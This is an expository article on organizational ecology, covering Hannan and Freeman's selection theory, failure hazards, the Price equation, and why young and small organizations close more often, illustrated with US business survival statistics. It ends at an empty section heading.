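# Organizational ecology: how selection among organizations favors those that persist and resist change

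## Populations of organizations and the idea of selection among them

Organizational ecology is a branch of sociology that explains the mix of organizations in a society by the rates at which different kinds are founded and fail. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman launched it in 1977 with the article *The Population Ecology of Organizations*. They proposed that the structures seen among organizations exist largely because organizations that did not fit their circumstances disappeared. Most theorists at the time instead explained an organization's structure by how its leaders had adapted it to its circumstances. Hannan and Freeman took their models from population biology, and later researchers have applied the approach to restaurants, newspapers, labor unions and many other kinds of organization.

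### Short lives and old employers

Most new businesses close within ten years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 79.6 percent of the US private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013 were still operating a year later, 50.6 percent after five years and 34.7 percent after ten. Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, puts survival to year 20 at roughly one in five and to year 30 at about 13 percent.

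The organizations that people work for look much more durable. Grimoldby (2026) reports in *The Age of Oregon's Private Business Establishments* that in March 2025, US establishments dating from before March 1993 made up 14 percent of the total but employed 38 percent of private-sector workers. Those less than a year old made up 11 percent and employed 3 percent. A randomly chosen private-sector worker was thus more than ten times as likely to be in a workplace over 32 years old as in one less than a year old.

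An establishment is usually a single site, and one firm can own many, so these figures include branches that a surviving company closed. But whole organizations disappear too, including large ones. *Organizational Ecology* (Carroll 1984), an early review of the field, collected several cases in reply to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had objected that large organizations rarely die. Of the companies on the Fortune 500 list in 1955, only 53.6 percent were still there in the same form in 1975. Of the thousands of American firms in business during the Revolution, 13 survived as independent firms in 1977 and seven more as recognizable divisions of others. Of 516 colleges founded in 16 states up to 1927, 412 had died. The Fortune figure is the weakest evidence of the three, since a company can drop off a list of the largest firms and stay in business.

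### The challenge to adaptation

Hannan and Freeman called the prevailing view the adaptation perspective. In this view, managers, or whichever coalition runs the organization, scan their surroundings for opportunities and threats, decide how to respond, and adjust the organization's structure accordingly. Hannan and Freeman accepted that this happens but doubted that it explains most of the variety among organizations, because organizations face heavy obstacles to change.

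Some obstacles to change are internal. Buildings, equipment and specialized staff are hard to convert to other uses, and leaders get incomplete information about what their own units are doing. Reorganization takes resources from some members now for a general benefit later, so those members resist it. Shared norms also rule out some options, and few research universities seriously consider giving up teaching when enrollment falls. External obstacles include legal barriers to entering or leaving a market and the loss of legitimacy when an organization drops an activity the public expects of it. A strategy that is rational for one organization may also stop being rational once all its competitors adopt it.

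The stronger these pressures are, the less organizations can adapt and the more selection explains. Their strength is an empirical matter and probably differs between kinds of organizations. In 1984 Hannan and Freeman went further and argued that selection itself favors organizations that resist change.

Hannan and Freeman's guiding question was "why are there so many kinds of organizations?" (quoted in Haveman and David's *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, 2008). It echoes a question that the ecologist G. E. Hutchinson had asked about animals. Amos Hawley, a sociologist of the previous generation, had already answered that the variety of organizations reflects the variety of environments. Hannan and Freeman found this sensible but incomplete because it lacked a mechanism. Organizations may match their environments because managers learn what works or because badly matched organizations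 have disappeared, and the match alone is not evidence for either explanation.

### What counts as an organization, a population, a founding and a failure

Organizational ecology studies formal organizations, which have stated goals, members and rules of authority, and can outlast any of the people in them. An organizational form is the set of features that defines a kind of organization, such as a newspaper or a labor union. Hannan and Freeman compared it to a blueprint for turning inputs into products and responses. A researcher can infer the blueprint from an organization's written rules, from what its members do, or from what members and outsiders regard as the proper way to organize.

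A population consists of all organizations of one form within a stated place and period. The 1977 definition, reproduced in Managing Research Library's *populations of organizations*, is "the form as it exists or is realized within a specified system." A population is narrower than an industry, because one industry can contain several forms. Its boundaries also depend partly on the researcher. Hannan and Freeman grouped organizations by their common vulnerability to environmental changes, and acknowledged that different studies would draw the boundaries differently.

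Whether a change counts as selection or adaptation depends on the unit being studied. When a company closes a failing division and expands a thriving one, a researcher studying companies sees adaptation, while one studying divisions sees selection among them. Hannan and Freeman acknowledged this ambiguity in a footnote and added that it goes away once the researcher settles on a unit. In organizational ecology, the unit is the whole organization.

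Researchers must also decide when an organization is born. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, note that researchers usually leave out attempts to organize. Some date the founding from when an operating body begins to take in resources and produce something, and others from legal incorporation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics dates a birth to the first quarter in which an establishment reports employees. A later starting point excludes ventures that failed before reaching it, which makes early life look safer than it was.

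Failure is even harder to define. Carroll lists three ways an organization can leave a population: it can dissolve, be absorbed by another organization, or change so radically that it no longer has the same form. But owners may consider a merger a success, and a radical transformation may be the successful adaptation that the rival theory predicts.

### Measuring the failure hazard

Survival percentages mix recent losses with old ones. Ecologists therefore work with the failure hazard, the chance that an organization fails in the next short period, given that it has survived so far. If T is the age at which an organization fails, the hazard at age t is

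h(t) = P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt, for a very small interval Δt.

The condition after the vertical bar restricts the calculation to organizations still alive at age t. In the 2013 group, 10.7 percent of the original establishments closed during their second year. Since 79.6 percent were still open when that year began, the yearly hazard was 10.7 / 79.6, or 13.4 percent. The same calculation for each year gives the following hazards.

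| Year of life | Still operating at year's end (%) | Closed during the year, of those that entered it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6 | 20.4 |
| 2 | 68.9 | 13.4 |
| 3 | 61.4 | 10.9 |
| 4 | 55.3 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 46.7 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 42.8 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 39.9 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 37.6 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 34.7 | 7.7 |

The hazard falls steeply at first, then unevenly, with a rise in the seventh year and another in the tenth. These establishments were all in their tenth year between March 2022 and March 2023, so nobody can tell from this group alone whether the tenth-year rise reflects their age or the state of the economy.

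To separate the effects of age from those of the historical period, researchers need organizations that reached the same age in different years. Ecologists build event histories from trade directories, official registers, old newspapers and other archives, recording when each organization began, when and how it ended, and when it changed in size or other ways. They then calculate the hazard, or failure rate, by dividing the number of failures by the total years organizations were at risk. If newspapers between five and ten years old operate for a combined 300 years at those ages and 12 fail, the hazard is 4 percent a year. Organizations still alive when the records stop contribute their years of operation and no failure, because leaving them out would overstate the hazard. With enough cases, a statistical model can estimate how the hazard varies with age, size, the number of competitors and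 economic conditions all at once.

Even a well-estimated failure rate can fall with age without any individual organization becoming safer. Singh and Lumsden point out that organizations may differ from the start in ways the data do not record, with the weaker ones failing first.

### Variation, selection and retention

The selection process is usually divided into variation, selection and retention. Carroll credits this outline to Howard Aldrich, an organizational sociologist who in 1979 adapted a scheme by Donald Campbell. Variation means that organizations differ, whether or not anyone can explain why. Selection means that some kinds of organization disappear at higher rates than others. A form that does well in one environment may do badly in another. Retention means that the favored traits last. Animals pass traits to the next generation by inheritance. An organization can in principle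 live forever, so retention mainly requires that survivors keep the traits that helped them and do not lose them through a series of small changes. As Freeman pointed out, the three processes run at the same time, although the list suggests a sequence.

Carroll also objected that both the scheme and the 1977 article make death look like the main force in selection. A form whose members die quickly can still spread if people found enough of them. In a study of restaurants, Freeman and Hannan had reasoned that entrepreneurs would be unlikely to keep founding the kind of firm that dies sooner. This is an assumption about births, so a study of deaths cannot test it.

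### Separating sorting from change within organizations

Singh and Lumsden state the field's classical principle as a claim about proportions: once founded, organizations are under strong pressure to stay as they are, and populations change largely through births and deaths. To test a claim with "largely" in it, one needs a way to divide a population's change into parts. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, devised one in the early 1970s. Let z be the trait of interest and w an organization's fitness. Duthie and Luque (2025), in *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, define fitness as births minus deaths plus one, so an organization that survives without offshoots scores 1 and one that fails scores 0. With bars for averages, Δ for change and E for the average over all the organizations present at the start, the Price equation is

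Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄.

The first term, sorting, is the change in the population's average that occurs because organizations with some traits survive or multiply more than others. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive when organizations with more of the trait have higher fitness. The second term, within-organization change, is the change that occurs because surviving organizations themselves alter.

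The new average weights each organization's new trait value, z + Δz, by its fitness, w, so it equals E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄, which is the sum of E(wz) / w̄ and E(wΔz) / w̄. By the definition of covariance, E(wz) equals Cov(w, z) + w̄z̄. Substituting this and subtracting the old average, z̄, gives the equation.

Suppose a population has 50 rigid organizations and 50 flexible ones, and let z be 1 for a rigid organization and 0 for a flexible one. Over a year, 90 percent of the rigid and 70 percent of the flexible organizations survive, and no new ones appear. That leaves 45 rigid and 35 flexible, so the average survival rate, w̄, is 0.8. The covariance between survival and z is 0.45 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.05, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.0625. The rigid share has risen from 50 to 56.25 percent although no organization has changed. Now suppose that 4 of the 35 surviving flexible organizations turn rigid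 during the year. The second term is 0.04 / 0.8 = 0.05, and the rigid share reaches 49 out of 80, or 61.25 percent. Sorting contributed 6.25 percentage points of the increase, and change within organizations contributed the other 5.

New foundings need a separate term because the equation in this form covers a closed population, in which every newcomer descends from an existing member. If newcomers without a parent make up a share m of next year's population, they shift the average by an additional m times the difference between their average and the survivors' average. This shift can outweigh all the other effects. If the four conversions are left out and 20 new flexible organizations replace the 20 that closed, the rigid share ends at 45 percent, lower than it began, even though rigid organizations survived at a higher rate than flexible ones that year.

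The definition of failure also affects how much of the rise is attributed to each cause. A researcher who treats the four conversions as radical transformations will record four deaths of flexible organizations and four foundings of rigid ones. The population still ends with 49 rigid organizations out of 80, but sorting now accounts for 9.2 points of the rise, founding for about 2, and change within organizations for none. A study that counts transformations as deaths will therefore tend to find more selection than one that does not.

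Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing, which is why some critics call it empty. Gardner answers that it supplies a general definition of selection, which no specific model can do. That seems enough to justify using it for organizations. Economists have applied it to the evolution of firms, as *The generalized Price equation* (2020) notes, though philosophers dispute whether organizations form Darwinian populations in the full sense. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution* applies it to online communities and labels the equation's second term "stochastic." That label suits organizations poorly because the term also includes every deliberate reorganization.

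A positive sorting term does not show that the trait caused survival. The rigid organizations might have survived because they were larger. They might also have been lucky, which is why Gardner recommends using expected fitness instead of actual survival.

### Two explanations of persistence

Sorting or striving could explain why a population is full of old organizations that seldom change. In sorting, organizations begin with many different traits, and only those whose traits happen to favor survival remain. This can happen without anyone in the surviving organizations aiming at survival. Striving is what an organization does to keep itself in existence, such as building reserves, lobbying for protection or finding a new purpose after achieving the old one. The two explanations do not correspond neatly to the two terms of the Price equation, because if organizations differ in how hard they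 strive, and the harder strivers survive more often, their advantage appears in the sorting term.

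## Why young organizations fail more often

The hazard among the US establishments that opened in 2013 was highest in their first year and had more than halved by their fifth. Young organizations tend to fail at higher rates than old ones, a pattern sociologists call the liability of newness. The American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the phrase in his 1965 handbook chapter *Social structure and organizations*.

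Stinchcombe defined an organization as "a set of stable social relations deliberately created" to keep accomplishing particular goals. A new organization has the goals but not yet the stable relations. Its members have to learn new roles, work out how those roles fit together, and settle what earns a reward. Stinchcombe wrote, as quoted in the blog post *Liability of Newness*, that this has high costs "in time, worry, conflict, and temporary inefficiency." He thought the problem was especially common in new types of organization, whose founders can rarely hire people who have done the same job elsewhere.

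The members of a new organization are also often strangers, who must rely on one another before they know who is reliable. The organization has few ties to lenders, suppliers or customers. It has to win customers from established competitors they already know, and Singh and Lumsden count failure to do so among the key causes of early death. Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that young organizations also fail more often because organizations become more inert with age and selection favors inert ones.

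How much all this matters should depend on the kind of organization. Ruef (2002), in *Unpacking the Liability of Aging*, notes that trade associations may operate out of the offices of organizations they represent and often raise few resources in their early years. Founding one causes little disruption, so its risk of failure can't fall much as it ages. A technology startup, by contrast, has to raise large sums and announce a product, and its backers may leave at the first sign of weakness.

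### Unions, chipmakers and newspapers

In 1983 John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan tested Stinchcombe's claim by estimating how death rates varied with age among national labor unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers. Young organizations died at higher rates in all three populations. Because the populations had little in common, the result is hard to attribute to conditions in one industry.

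Freeman, Carroll and Hannan also separated deaths by dissolution from deaths by merger into another organization, and found that age affected the two differently. The difficulties Stinchcombe described explain why a new organization dissolves, but not why another organization would want to absorb it, which usually requires that it has built something worth having. Young organizations also tend to be small, so an apparent effect of age could be an effect of size, but controlling for size did not remove the effect of age.

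Longer records for unions support the same conclusion. Among US national unions between 1836 and 1985, the risks of disbanding, being absorbed and merging each fell steadily with age.

### Honeymoons and old age

Some studies have found that the risk of failure rises before it falls. In *Organizational Mortality*, a study of firms registered with the Munich Chamber of Commerce, Brüderl and Schüßler (1990) described a "liability of adolescence" as well as the liability of newness. The firms' monthly hazard of failure peaked at 0.018, according to Yang and Aldrich (2017) in *"The liability of newness" revisited*.

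The usual explanation is that new organizations have a honeymoon period, when their founders' initial money and their supporters' trust can keep them going for a while even if business is bad. The risk of failure rises as these run out, then falls among the organizations that have found new funds or started to succeed. Staber (1989), in *Age-dependence and Historical Effects on the Failure Rates of Worker Cooperatives*, found an unusually long honeymoon among cooperatives created in Atlantic Canada between 1940 and 1987, which seldom failed in their early years and were most likely to fail in their fifth.

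Ruef offers another explanation that does not depend on starting resources. Many founders wait months or years before they hire anyone or deliver a first product. Each step can expose a weakness in the idea or the founder, so postponing it can also delay failure.

The risk of failure can also rise when organizations are old. *Establishment Exits in Germany* (2012) used a sample of half of all West German establishments between 1975 and 2006. Establishments up to five years old were much more likely to close than older ones. But as establishments aged further, the exit rate reached a minimum and then rose, which the study calls a liability of aging.

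Ruef describes two reasons why old organizations might become more fragile. Under obsolescence, an organization keeps the strategy and structure of its early years while the world around it changes. Under senescence, it accumulates rules, sunk costs and entrenched leaders, and becomes less effective even if nothing outside changes. In an unchanging environment, only senescence would raise the hazard of failure. Real environments rarely stay the same, and researchers who have not measured how fast they change will struggle to tell the two apart.

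Within one population, the failure rate can rise early in organizations' lives, decline for a long time, and rise again late. Yang and Aldrich note that researchers agreed on the long decline but still disagreed about the first months.

### How chance alone can produce these patterns

In 1991 the management scholar Daniel Levinthal proposed a model in which the risk of failure changes with age even though no organization learns anything. Each organization has a stock of capital, which can include goodwill as well as money. The stock moves up or down at random, in a random walk, and the organization fails when the stock reaches zero.

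In a small version of the model, an organization's capital rises by one unit each year with probability 1/4, falls by one unit with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays the same. The table gives the hazard for three groups. Organizations in the first group start with one unit, and those in the other two start with two. In the third group, conditions worsen after year 5, and capital then falls by one unit each year with probability 1/2 and never rises.

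| Year | Start with 1 unit (%) | Start with 2 units (%) | Start with 2 units, worse conditions from year 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 7.1 | 5.2 | 10.4 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 4.8 | 14.3 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 17.6 |

Organizations that start with one unit can fail immediately, and their hazard of failure falls every year, a pattern called the liability of newness. Organizations that start with two units cannot fail in the first year. Their hazard climbs to a peak in year 3 and then declines, a pattern called the liability of adolescence. In the last group, the hazard also peaks in adolescence, but it rises again later in life.

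In the first two groups, age itself does not affect the risk of failure. An eight-year-old organization with one unit left is in as much danger as a new one with one unit. The organizations start out identical, but the hazard falls with age because the survivors are mostly those that have moved away from zero by chance.

Gaël Le Mens, Michael Hannan and László Pólos added learning to this picture in 2011. In their version,

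capital(t) = capital(t − 1) + performance(t) + shock(t),

where the shock is random, failure again comes at zero, and performance improves with age. A young organization that performs badly loses capital in most years. If it started with little, it is in most danger at the beginning, and the hazard falls as it learns. A large starting stock postpones the danger. Early losses eat into the stock and push the hazard up until performance has improved enough to rebuild it. The same kind of organization can therefore show a liability of newness or a liability of adolescence, depending on how much its founders put in.

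If performance always improves, the model does not naturally produce a late rise in the hazard. It can produce one if organizations find it harder to adapt as they age, because their performance then falls behind a changing environment and even a large stock shrinks.

The model helps to explain why studies of different populations disagree, but researchers seldom observe the stock of capital directly. Some combination of starting stock, performance and shocks can produce almost any curve, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model unless researchers measure at least one of the three.

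### The failures that registries miss

Yang and Aldrich think the dispute about the first months arose because most researchers began tracking organizations too late. The difficulties Stinchcombe described begin when people start to organize, but researchers usually draw their samples from public registers, which a business enters only after overcoming some of those difficulties. Attempts that collapse earlier never appear in the registers, and their absence may explain some of the honeymoon in registry data.

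Yang and Aldrich observed the earlier period using the Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics II, a survey that screened 31,845 US adults in 2005 for people who were starting a business. Interviewers returned every year until 2011. Yang and Aldrich excluded people who had only an idea, ventures already more than five years old, and cases with missing data. That left 1,030 ventures, each dated from its founders' first steps.

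Even this survey missed ventures that had folded before the first interview, a problem statisticians call left truncation. Ignoring it would make young ventures seem less likely to fail than they are, because a venture that was a year old at its first interview had to survive that year to be in the sample. Yang and Aldrich therefore counted each venture as at risk only from its first interview onward.

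About half of the ventures ended during the study. The monthly hazard was about 0.031 at the start and fell continuously to 0.015 by month 40, with no honeymoon period. A little under a third of ventures would end within a year at the first rate, and about a sixth at the second. Yang and Aldrich give their highest hazard as 0.026 in one passage, which conflicts with the 0.031 they report for the start, but both figures are well above the Munich peak of 0.018.

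Only 49 percent of the ventures registered with a government agency, and 10 percent were listed with Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-reporting company. A study based on either source would have missed at least half of them.

The comparison with Munich is still loose because the two studies cover different countries and decades, and because the failures Yang and Aldrich count include many attempts that other researchers would not call organizations. More than half of their ventures had a single owner. For some of these, the early hazard probably measures how quickly one person gives up on a plan, which has little to do with strangers learning to work together.

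Yang and Aldrich's results on the causes of failure partly support Stinchcombe. Ventures whose founders signed an agreement on ownership shares had a 46 percent lower hazard of failure. The hazard was 38 percent lower for ventures that joined a trade association, 32 percent lower for those that retained an accountant, 30 percent lower for those that retained a lawyer and 26 percent lower for those that prepared a business plan. These estimates control for whether the venture was covering its expenses. First-year investment no longer mattered once the analysis included later investment. Yang and Aldrich conclude that survival depends more on what founders do after starting than on what they bring with them.

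That conclusion may be too strong. Founders who can see that a venture is promising have more reason to pay an accountant, and controlling for current cash flow does not account for their expectations. The data gave less support to the argument about strangers, since ventures whose owners had worked together before were no less likely to fail. But only 8 percent of ventures had such owners, so this was a weak test.

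### A falling hazard without aging

All these curves describe groups, and a group's hazard can fall while every member's stays the same. Suppose that in the earlier example of 50 rigid and 50 flexible organizations, each rigid one has a 10 percent chance of failing every year and each flexible one has a 30 percent chance.

The 20 failures in year 1, a rate of 20 percent, leave 45 rigid and 35 flexible organizations. In year 2, the expected number of failures is 4.5 + 10.5 = 15 out of 80, or 18.75 percent. About 33 rigid and 12 flexible organizations enter year 5, when the failure rate is about 15.4 percent. The rate keeps falling toward 10 percent as the flexible organizations disappear. A researcher who did not know about the two kinds would see a liability of newness, although no individual organization's risk of failure falls as it ages.

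The Price equation gives the size of the effect. Let the trait z be an organization's own chance of failing this year. Its expected fitness w is then 1 − z, so the covariance of w and z is minus the variance of z. If nobody's chance changes, the second term of the equation is zero and

Δz̄ = −Var(z) / (1 − z̄).

In the example, the variance is 0.01 and z̄ is 0.2, so the rate falls by 0.01 / 0.8, or 1.25 percentage points, from 20 to 18.75 percent. Since a variance cannot be negative, fixed differences always lower a group's hazard.

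Fixed differences between establishments can greatly lower a group's closure rate as the group ages. Suppose that 24 percent of new establishments have a 60 percent chance of closing each year, the other 76 percent have an 8 percent chance, and neither chance changes. The group's closure rates over five years would be 20.5, 14.3, 10.9, 9.3 and 8.6 percent. Each is within one percentage point of the actual rate for the US establishments that opened in 2013. Nothing suggests that real establishments come in two such kinds, but survival figures alone cannot rule it out.

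Sorting can even hide a rise in each organization's risk of failure. If every organization in the example of 100 became one percentage point more likely to fail in year 2, the group's failure rate would still drop from 20 to 19.75 percent, and the population would appear to be maturing.

The most direct way to separate sorting from real aging is to measure the differences between organizations. Singh and Lumsden point out that age often stands in for other things that change over time, such as skills or outside support. If the effect of age shrinks when researchers include these factors, the factors account for part of it. Ruef took this approach with data on 766 businesses founded between 1945 and 1999, concentrating on the resources founders supplied and how they dealt with the outside world. But some differences, such as founders' judgment or the quality of an idea, may never be recorded.

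Researchers can also build unmeasured differences into the statistical model. They give each organization a hidden level of risk, and the model estimates both how widely these levels vary and how age affects the hazard. Singh and Lumsden report that Hannan did this in 1988 and still found that the hazard fell with age. This is the best evidence they cite against pure sorting. But because an organization fails only once, researchers can't observe its individual hazard, so they have to assume how the hidden risk is distributed, and a different assumption could change the result.

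Rises in the hazard are easier to interpret because fixed differences can only lower a group's hazard. The late increase among West German establishments must therefore reflect some change in the establishments or their surroundings. To find out which kind of change matters, *Paradise Lost?*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, distinguished the age of each commune from the age of the design it followed, since a new commune can follow an old design. The study found strong evidence for both maturation, which makes a commune safer as it gains experience, and senescence, which makes it more fragile later. Designs also became safer to follow as they gained acceptance, but the evidence that they went out of date was weaker.

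## Why small organizations fail more often

Small organizations tend to fail at higher rates than large ones, which sociologists call the liability of smallness. Singh and Lumsden reviewed the research in 1990 and found strong support for it, with few exceptions. Most young organizations are small, so their size may explain some of the risk attributed to their age.

### Capital, taxes, regulation and workers

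In 1986, Howard Aldrich and the management scholar Ellen Auster gave four reasons for the liability of smallness. Small organizations have more trouble raising capital and competing for workers, their owners have tax incentives to sell, and regulation burdens them more.

A lender has to investigate a borrower whether the loan is for $50,000 or $5 million, so a small loan costs more per dollar lent. Small borrowers also tend to have less property to pledge as collateral. A bad year can therefore close a small firm when a larger rival could have borrowed enough to survive it.

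Owners have a tax incentive to sell where the law taxes capital gains at a lower rate than ordinary income. Suppose a firm would earn its owner $100,000 a year for ten years, taxed at 35 percent, and a larger company offers $900,000 for it, taxed at 20 percent. The owner would keep $650,000 by staying in business and $720,000 by selling. If the buyer borrows the money, it can deduct the interest from its taxable income, which lets it offer more. A small firm that is doing well can therefore disappear because its owner sells it. The strength of this incentive depends on the tax law of the time and place.

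Regulation burdens small firms more than large ones because complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever the firm's size. The SBA Office of Advocacy, a US government office that speaks for small firms, reports in *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) that businesses with fewer than 500 employees take in $265 for every dollar they spend on federal paperwork, while larger ones take in $572. Paperwork therefore takes up more than twice as large a share of a small firm's revenue, though still under 0.4 percent. The office also repeats an estimate by the National Association of Manufacturers that all federal regulation costs manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees $50,100 per employee a year, against just over $29,000 for the average manufacturer. The association lobbies for manufacturers, so it has an interest in a high figure. Neither comparison measures how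 many firms close because of regulation.

Large organizations can offer workers more security and a ladder of internal promotions, which economists call an internal labor market. The small employer's disadvantage may be partly self-reinforcing, because workers who know that small employers often close have a reason to avoid them, and an employer that can't hire good workers is more likely to close.

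### How reserves absorb a shock

Size may also protect an organization because a larger stock of money, equipment and goodwill can absorb a larger loss. In the random-walk model, an organization with more capital is further from zero. But a large organization also has larger bills, and its losses may grow in proportion to its size. The argument holds only if there is some reason for losses to grow more slowly than size.

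One reason small organizations fail more often is that they have fewer units across which to pool risk. Suppose a company has n branches that break even on average, and each branch's yearly result is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The company holds reserves of s per branch, or ns in all. If the branches' results are independent, good years at some offset bad years at others, and the standard deviation of the company's total result is s√n. The company runs out of money only if its result falls at least √n standard deviations below average. The chance of that in one year is 15.9 percent with one branch, 2.3 percent with four and 0.1 percent with nine.

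If every branch has the same good and bad years, the standard deviation of the total is ns, and the chance stays at 15.9 percent however many branches there are. Pooling therefore protects a large company against local mishaps but does little against a recession. Yet Crane, Decker and colleagues (2022), in *Business Exit During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that US firms with fewer than five employees account for most of the rise in business exits during downturns. Small firms may have smaller reserves relative to their costs, or find it harder to borrow when credit is tight. They also have less room to shrink. A company with 1,000 employees can dismiss 100 and carry on, but a company with two can hardly cut its staff without closing.

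Outside money can substitute for reserves. Crane and colleagues estimate that fewer than 200,000 US establishments beyond the usual number closed in the first year of the pandemic, which would put the exit rate a quarter to a third above normal. They note that government support may have kept some businesses from closing. Axios (2025) reported from federal data that 51.6 percent of the businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still open in March 2024. That is slightly above the average five-year survival rate of 49.2 percent for 1994 to 2022, even though these businesses were very young when the pandemic began.

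A company may have large reserves because its managers worked to protect it or because it happened to have several good years. The reserves absorb a loss equally well either way, so the company's survival is poor evidence that anyone worked for it.

### Separating size from age

New US firms had an average of four employees in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Figures Grimoldby reports for March 2025 imply that establishments opened before March 1993 had, on average, about ten times as many workers as those less than a year old.

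When older organizations also tend to be larger, an effect of size can be mistaken for an effect of age, and vice versa. Suppose every small organization has a 20 percent chance of failing each year and every large one a 5 percent chance, whatever its age. If 90 percent of young organizations and 40 percent of old ones are small, the young will fail at a rate of 18.5 percent and the old at 11 percent. A researcher who recorded only age would find a liability of newness that was entirely due to size.

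The simplest way to separate the effects of age and size is to compare organizations of about the same size. Among US firms with fewer than five employees, Crane and colleagues report yearly exit rates above 20 percent for the newest firms and well below 10 percent for those at least ten years old. These firms are so close in size that size can't explain much of the gap. Sorting could still explain it, if the weakest firms close first and only the stronger ones reach ten years.

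With detailed records, researchers can put both variables into one model. A common kind has the form

h = exp(a + b log(size) + c log(age)),

where h is the failure hazard and the data determine a, b and c. A negative b means that larger organizations fail less often than smaller ones of the same age, and a negative c means that older organizations fail less often than younger ones of the same size. If a researcher leaves size out, c picks up part of its effect. The formula also forces the effect of size to run in one direction, so finding out whether very large organizations are in danger too requires an extra term, such as the square of log(size).

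Researchers also have to decide when to measure size. A firm that opens with 20 employees may dwindle to three before it closes. Measured by current size, this is the failure of a tiny firm, although the shrinking was a symptom of the problems that closed it. Size at founding avoids this problem because later troubles cannot alter it, but a firm that grew from three employees to 300 would still count as small. Including both measures lets a researcher test whether a large start still helps once current size is taken into account. The available measure also varies with the population. Singh and Lumsden describe a study of voluntary social service organizations that used the number of board members at founding.

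In 1983, Freeman, Carroll and Hannan found that age still mattered after controlling for size. They also found a liability of smallness and a liability of bigness, meaning a raised death rate among large organizations. None of Aldrich and Auster's four disadvantages would explain the liability of bigness. Mergers might, because the study counted them as deaths and a large organization has more that another would want to absorb.

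### US closures by age and size

The SBA Office of Advocacy gives average survival rates for US establishments with employees between 1994 and 2022. If a share S of a group survives n years, the average yearly closing rate is 1 − S^(1/n). The table shows this rate for four stages of an establishment's life.

| Stage of life | Survived the stage, of those that entered it (%) | Average yearly closing rate (%) |
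|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | 67.7 | 17.7 |
| Years 3–5 | 72.7 | 10.1 |
| Years 6–10 | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Years 11–15 | 76.1 | 5.3 |

Figures by size are harder to compare with these because the most detailed ones count lost jobs. The next table groups the size classes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average percentage share of gross job gains and gross job losses*, which covers the third quarter of 1992 to the first quarter of 2025.

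| Employees in the firm | Share of jobs lost at closing firms (%) | Share of jobs lost at shrinking firms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 56.7 | 7.5 |
| 5–19 | 26.7 | 23.2 |
| 20–99 | 12.1 | 25.0 |
| 100–499 | 3.3 | 17.1 |
| 500 or more | 1.2 | 27.3 |

The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The bureau divides a firm's job losses among all the size classes it passes through as it shrinks, so when a 30-person firm closes, four of the lost jobs count in the first row. But when a 100-person firm closes, it adds four lost jobs to the first row, 15 to the second and 80 to the third. The shares in the first column fall steeply from row to row, whereas they would rise at first if such firms made up much of the total.

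Exiting firms also tend to be small. Crane and colleagues report that about 7.5 percent of US firms exited each year between 2015 and 2018, and that these firms accounted for about 2 percent of employment. The average exiting firm was therefore a little over a quarter the size of the average firm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Summary* (2026) counts 310,000 establishment deaths in the second quarter of 2025, which eliminated 923,000 jobs, or about three per establishment.

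Poleg reports in *Factory Closures Are Concentrated Among Small and Young Establishments* that the smallest manufacturing establishments accounted for 77.1 percent of closures in the year to March 2025. Young establishments closed at about 3.9 times the rate of those that had lasted a decade or more. Poleg omitted plants with 100 or more employees because the bureau withholds those figures. If most plants were very small, they would account for a large share of closures even if plants of every size closed at the same rate.

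Some of the pattern in tables like these depends on how the agencies measure size and calculate exit rates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Research Data on Business Employment Dynamics by Age and Size* measures size in two ways, either by employment in March of the previous year or by the average of that figure and employment in the current March. Under the second method, an establishment that goes from eight workers to none counts as having four, so every closing establishment is recorded at half its earlier size. The Census Bureau calculates exit rates by dividing exits by the average number of establishments at the start and end of the year. If 20 of 100 establishments close and none open, the exit rate is 22.2 percent, although the chance of closing was 20 percent.

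Annual snapshots also miss establishments that open and close between two counts. Using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' quarterly records, the SBA Office of Advocacy reports about 1.2 million permanent closures in 2023. Crane and colleagues use the Census Bureau's annual records and estimate about 600,000 a year for 2015 to 2018. They mention short-lived establishments and possible discrepancies between the two sources as reasons the quarterly and annual counts differ.

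Even perfect counts of closures by size wouldn't show whether small firms fail more often because of the disadvantages that Aldrich and Auster described. The pattern could also arise because small firms are common in industries where firms of every size close often, or because they have less experienced owners.

### Exits that are not failures

Some owners close a sound business because they want to retire. Others get rich by selling to a larger company, but a study that treats every disappearance as a failure will count the sale as one. The labor bureau tries to link an establishment's records before and after a change of ownership, so a shop that keeps operating under a new owner should not appear as a closing, though it may still disappear from a list of independent firms.

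Researchers who know how each organization ended can estimate a separate hazard for each kind of exit. If 12 of 100 small firms dissolve in a year and 2 are bought, while 3 of 100 large firms dissolve and 9 are bought, the total exit rates are similar, at 14 and 12 percent, but the small firms dissolve four times as often. A sale is not always a success, because some owners sell only to avoid bankruptcy. The sale price, or the firm's profits before the sale, would be better evidence of success.

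Small organizations can also outlast large rivals without growing or selling the business. When a few large companies dominate the center of a market, small specialists may do well serving customers at its edges. The liability of smallness describes a tendency across a population, and an individual organization's position in its market can outweigh it.

### Size and resistance to change

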